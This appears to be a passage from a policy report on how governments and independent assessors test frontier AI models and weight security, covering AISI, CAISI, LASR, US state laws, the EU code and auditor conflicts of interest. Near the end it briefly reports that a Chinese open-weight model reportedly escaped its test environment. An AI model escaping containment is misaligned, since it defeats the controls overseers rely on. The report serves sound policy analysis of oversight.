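According to Beaumont, AISI's director, the UK government also has broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with AISI. In May 2026, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience.

The US has similar arrangements. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, the day AISI announced its work with Microsoft, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may provide models with their safeguards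 reduced or removed.

By then, CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Such agreements can therefore continue under a new government with a different purpose. The government may later ask a developer for different tests from those it first agreed to, and results from the two periods may not be comparable.

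Beaumont says developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the government bodies did help developers by finding new flaws, including two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI quickly fixed. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, attributes the more sophisticated discoveries and faster repairs to early access, live information from the safeguards and sustained contact between the teams.

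The public usually sees only part of what the tests find. AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* then gave combined results showing general trends. OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of the flaws that AISI and CAISI found, but the companies and the government choose which ones to disclose.

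### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The UK government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 as a partnership between government, universities and industry. Its members include Oxford University, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast, two government departments, the intelligence agencies and Plexal, a company that connects the laboratory with businesses.

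LASR studies how to protect AI systems from attack and the dangers that AI poses to others, and it aims to bring new security products to market. A company can describe its difficulties in adopting AI, give researchers real examples of vulnerabilities, or apply to a programme that helps it develop and test a product. These activities serve a different purpose from AISI's testing contracts, in which the government buys a defined piece of work.

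LASR could be especially useful for problems that no single client would pay a firm to solve, such as how to make models resist hostile text reliably. The intelligence agencies can also steer researchers towards the threats the agencies consider most serious. However, an agency may not be able to explain to a university why a problem matters, and a company may hesitate to describe its weaknesses in a group that includes possible competitors. Because LASR has commercial goals, it could also favour problems that lead to a product over equally important ones that do not.

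AISI lists LASR among its partners, so it could get new methods from LASR and try them on models that developers have agreed to share.

### How the arrangements compare

The table compares the three arrangements. The contract terms are the standard ones, which individual contracts may change.

| | Paid contract with a firm | Voluntary agreement with a developer | LASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | Each side apparently covers its own costs | Plexal gives no breakdown |
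| Who grants access to models | The developer, unless the firm uses public or downloadable models | The developer | Depends on the project |
| Who sees the findings | The government, which owns new work and controls its release | The government and the developer, with selected results made public | Depends on the project, with some work meant for commercial use |
| How either side can leave | The government with 90 days' notice, the firm normally only over unpaid bills | Either side can stop cooperating | Plexal gives no terms |

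AISI often needs both a contract with a firm and a voluntary agreement with a developer. If it hires a firm to attack an unreleased model, the contract sets out the firm's duties to AISI but does not oblige the developer to give the firm access. The developer may trust AISI's staff but object to an outside company, particularly one that also works for its rivals. AISI then has to do the work itself, negotiate access for the firm, or give the firm less sensitive work, such as building the tasks without seeing the model.

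Developers also hire assessors directly. Google DeepMind, for example, names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts that help test its models. This gives assessors access to the models, but the developer pays for their work and may control what they can publish.

If a developer ended its agreement with AISI, AISI could still hire a firm to attack the developer's public products. But AISI would lose access to models before they go on sale and to versions without safeguards, and it could no longer see which filter had stopped an attack. The firm would have only the black-box access of an ordinary customer.

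## What the law requires, and how independent assessors are

Voluntary agreements bind a developer only as long as it wants to cooperate, so California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish how they protect their weights and how they use outside assessors. None of these laws sets a minimum standard of weight security, and only Illinois requires an outside audit.

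### The state laws

The three laws share much of their wording. New York and Illinois define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they put the main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold is based on computing rather than capability, so a developer that trains a dangerous model with fewer calculations could fall outside the law.

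California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to protecting "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders, and to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also summarise to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though it could apparently comply by saying that none were.

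New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same two duties as California's code, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats the two duties and adds an annual audit. The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

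According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include this requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement from earlier drafts of its AI safety law.

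According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the idea behind SB 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The law does much more to support company design and disclosure than government checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state might catch only egregious violations, and that a company could lawfully announce that it does almost nothing about a risk. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework, though it must explain the change within 30 days.

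In New York and Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines make a precise promise, such as a fixed cap on outgoing data, riskier to publish than a vague one. They are also small. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

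Developers may not have to report the theft of model weights. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but counts weight theft as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Illinois uses the same definition. If a foreign state copied a developer's best model and kept it for its own research, the developer might have no duty under this clause to tell anyone. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, so it could close part of this gap without a new law.

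The New York and Illinois laws also do not define "unreleased". The word might cover all weights a developer has kept to itself, or only those of models not yet on sale. Under the narrower reading, a developer would not have to describe how it protects the weights of its main commercial product.

### The European code and the UK

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, each developer sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop, including insiders and non-state attackers from outside the company. The American laws are less specific and let developers decide which attackers to defend against.

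The code also calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception allows for the shortage of assessors, but a developer that sets demanding terms may be more likely to find nobody.

| Rule | Weight security | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
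| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Describe the practices that protect unreleased weights | Describe the use of third parties, and summarise their involvement in each new model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, in detail | The same, in detail |
| Illinois, SB 315 (these duties from January 2028) | The same as California | The same as California, plus an annual independent audit |
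| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Set a goal that names the attackers, and take measures to meet it | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |

The UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, and ministers later said that a bill would make AISI's voluntary agreements with developers binding. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

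The Illinois auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. If a developer promises to encrypt its weights and limit who can copy them, the auditor should check that it does. The auditor does not have to judge whether those measures would stop a criminal group or an intelligence service. But the auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and the auditor may recommend improvements.

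The law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. These precautions limit leaks, but they make it harder to re-examine the evidence if the audit later turns out to be wrong.

The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns most of its income from testing a developer's models could also audit that developer. The Act also does not create a body to approve auditors. Auditors need experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models,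 but the Act does not mention experience in breaking into networks or protecting weights.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, for example, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. Findings about weights are among the most likely to be redacted. Even so, the Illinois law is the only one of the three state laws that will regularly give the public an outsider's view of whether a developer kept its promises. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as having no equivalent in California or New York.

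Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

### The federal review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold, after consulting other officials.

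The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

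Participation may be less voluntary in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows the government might do this has a strong reason to cooperate early. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

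The order sets no standard for how developers guard their weights. It requires "appropriate" protection for the access developers give the government, and the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models could make federal systems a target. A separate presidential memorandum, signed on 5 June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, which would be most useful at the upper security levels.

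Very little about the review is public. The White House said it had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shown it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Conner reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and found it unclear whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models.

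*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), an article in the trade publication DIGITIMES, reports that open-weight models from US companies are exempt from the review. The review applies only to models above a capability threshold, so the exemption matters only for open models strong enough to cross it, whose developers could not take the weights back after release. This weakens one possible defence of the exemption, which is that open models usually trail the best closed ones, so the government will often have tested similar capabilities already. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also points out that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reportedly escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

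The administration has since turned to outside assessors as well. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is not binding. On 3 December the chairs of the federal AI task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Four weeks is too short to build a new auditing firm, so developers will probably choose firms they already know.

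### When the developer is the customer

In a commercial assessment, the developer normally picks the assessor, pays it, decides what it may see and has a say in what it publishes. This can distort the result even if the assessor is honest. The developer can leave a weak system out of scope or publish only favourable reports. The assessor may also hesitate to give a harsh rating to a client whose next contract it needs.

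One firm can have several roles, as Irregular does. It has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and it wrote a design for protecting weights with Anthropic. One of its founders also co-wrote the RAND study. If a developer hired Irregular to check a system based on the Anthropic design, the firm would be judging its own ideas. Its report on GPT-6 Astra does not suggest that it flatters clients, but readers see only what Irregular and its clients publish.

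People also move between these organisations. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Another author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' summaries of catastrophic risk under SB 53. These moves show how small the field is, but they don't make the report wrong.

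### Why this may be tolerable

Few people can do this work, as the UK's early uncontested contracts and the 2030 date in California's draft suggest. A rule that excluded every firm with ties to a developer might leave only assessors who could not find the flaws.

A firm with several clients depends less on any one of them and can recognise mistakes it has seen elsewhere. It also has an incentive to protect its reputation, because clients gain little from the approval of a firm known to approve everything. This incentive is weaker when reports stay private, because outsiders cannot tell which firm missed a flaw.

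Companies choose and pay their AI assessors, as they do their financial auditors, but few of the protections that apply to auditing apply to AI assessment. Defenders can also point out that investors still rely on financial audits, though the comparison supports the critics at least as much. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and the next year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors, banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and making the lead partners on an audit rotate every five years. Financial auditors also work to detailed accounting standards.

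### Why it may not be

There is experimental evidence that auditors report differently depending on who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories cut their pollution. AI assessors may behave better than the Gujarat auditors did, since security flaws are often easy to demonstrate. But a judgement such as "adequately protected" leaves more room for leniency than a pollution reading does.

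The concentration of assessment work in a few firms is a separate danger, because one firm's mistake can affect several clients, as happened with Irregular's test environments in 2026. If the same firms design the tests, rate their difficulty and advise governments, they may also share blind spots that no client will notice.

Having a developer hire its own assessor works best when the developer wants to find its own weaknesses, because it then has little reason to choose a lenient firm. It is much less suitable for convincing a regulator or the public that the developer is secure, because the developer then benefits from a favorable report whether or not it is accurate.

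### Possible remedies

An accreditation body could check assessors' skills and withdraw approval from firms that did careless work. It could also require separate qualifications for testing models and for testing weight security, which Illinois does not. But it would need agreed methods to judge firms against, and those methods are still immature. Strict entry requirements could protect the few firms that already dominate the market.

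Rotating firms would stop any one of them from becoming too close to a client, and a new firm may find flaws that the last one missed, as the two WhatsApp reviews suggest. But each new assessor needs time to understand the system and becomes another possible target for thieves. With so few firms available, changing the lead staff may be more practical than changing the firm every year.

Pooled funding addresses the conflict of interest most directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a neutral body would choose the assessor. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, so legislators could extend those fees to cover audits. The neutral body would need protection from political pressure and industry lobbying.

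The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes another way to avoid relying on developers' money. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. It recommends that the Department of Defense use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

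This would make the assessors independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which already has contracts with the centres, so the centres might be reluctant to contradict the department. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would let a company see why it was refused early access to a model.

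Public reporting would be the easiest change. Without describing any flaws, a developer could disclose who assessed it, how much it paid the firm that year, what was out of scope and whether it could veto publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audits should also state a level of assurance, ranging from a time-limited examination to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers could then distinguish a two-week review from a year of close access, although a firm could still judge the developer too leniently at any level.

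These measures depend on each other, since rotation and neutral selection achieve little if only two or three firms can do the work. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and the shortage of assessors is a good reason to begin there. Illinois has about a year before its first audits, which is enough time to define "financial interest" but probably not to train many new auditors.
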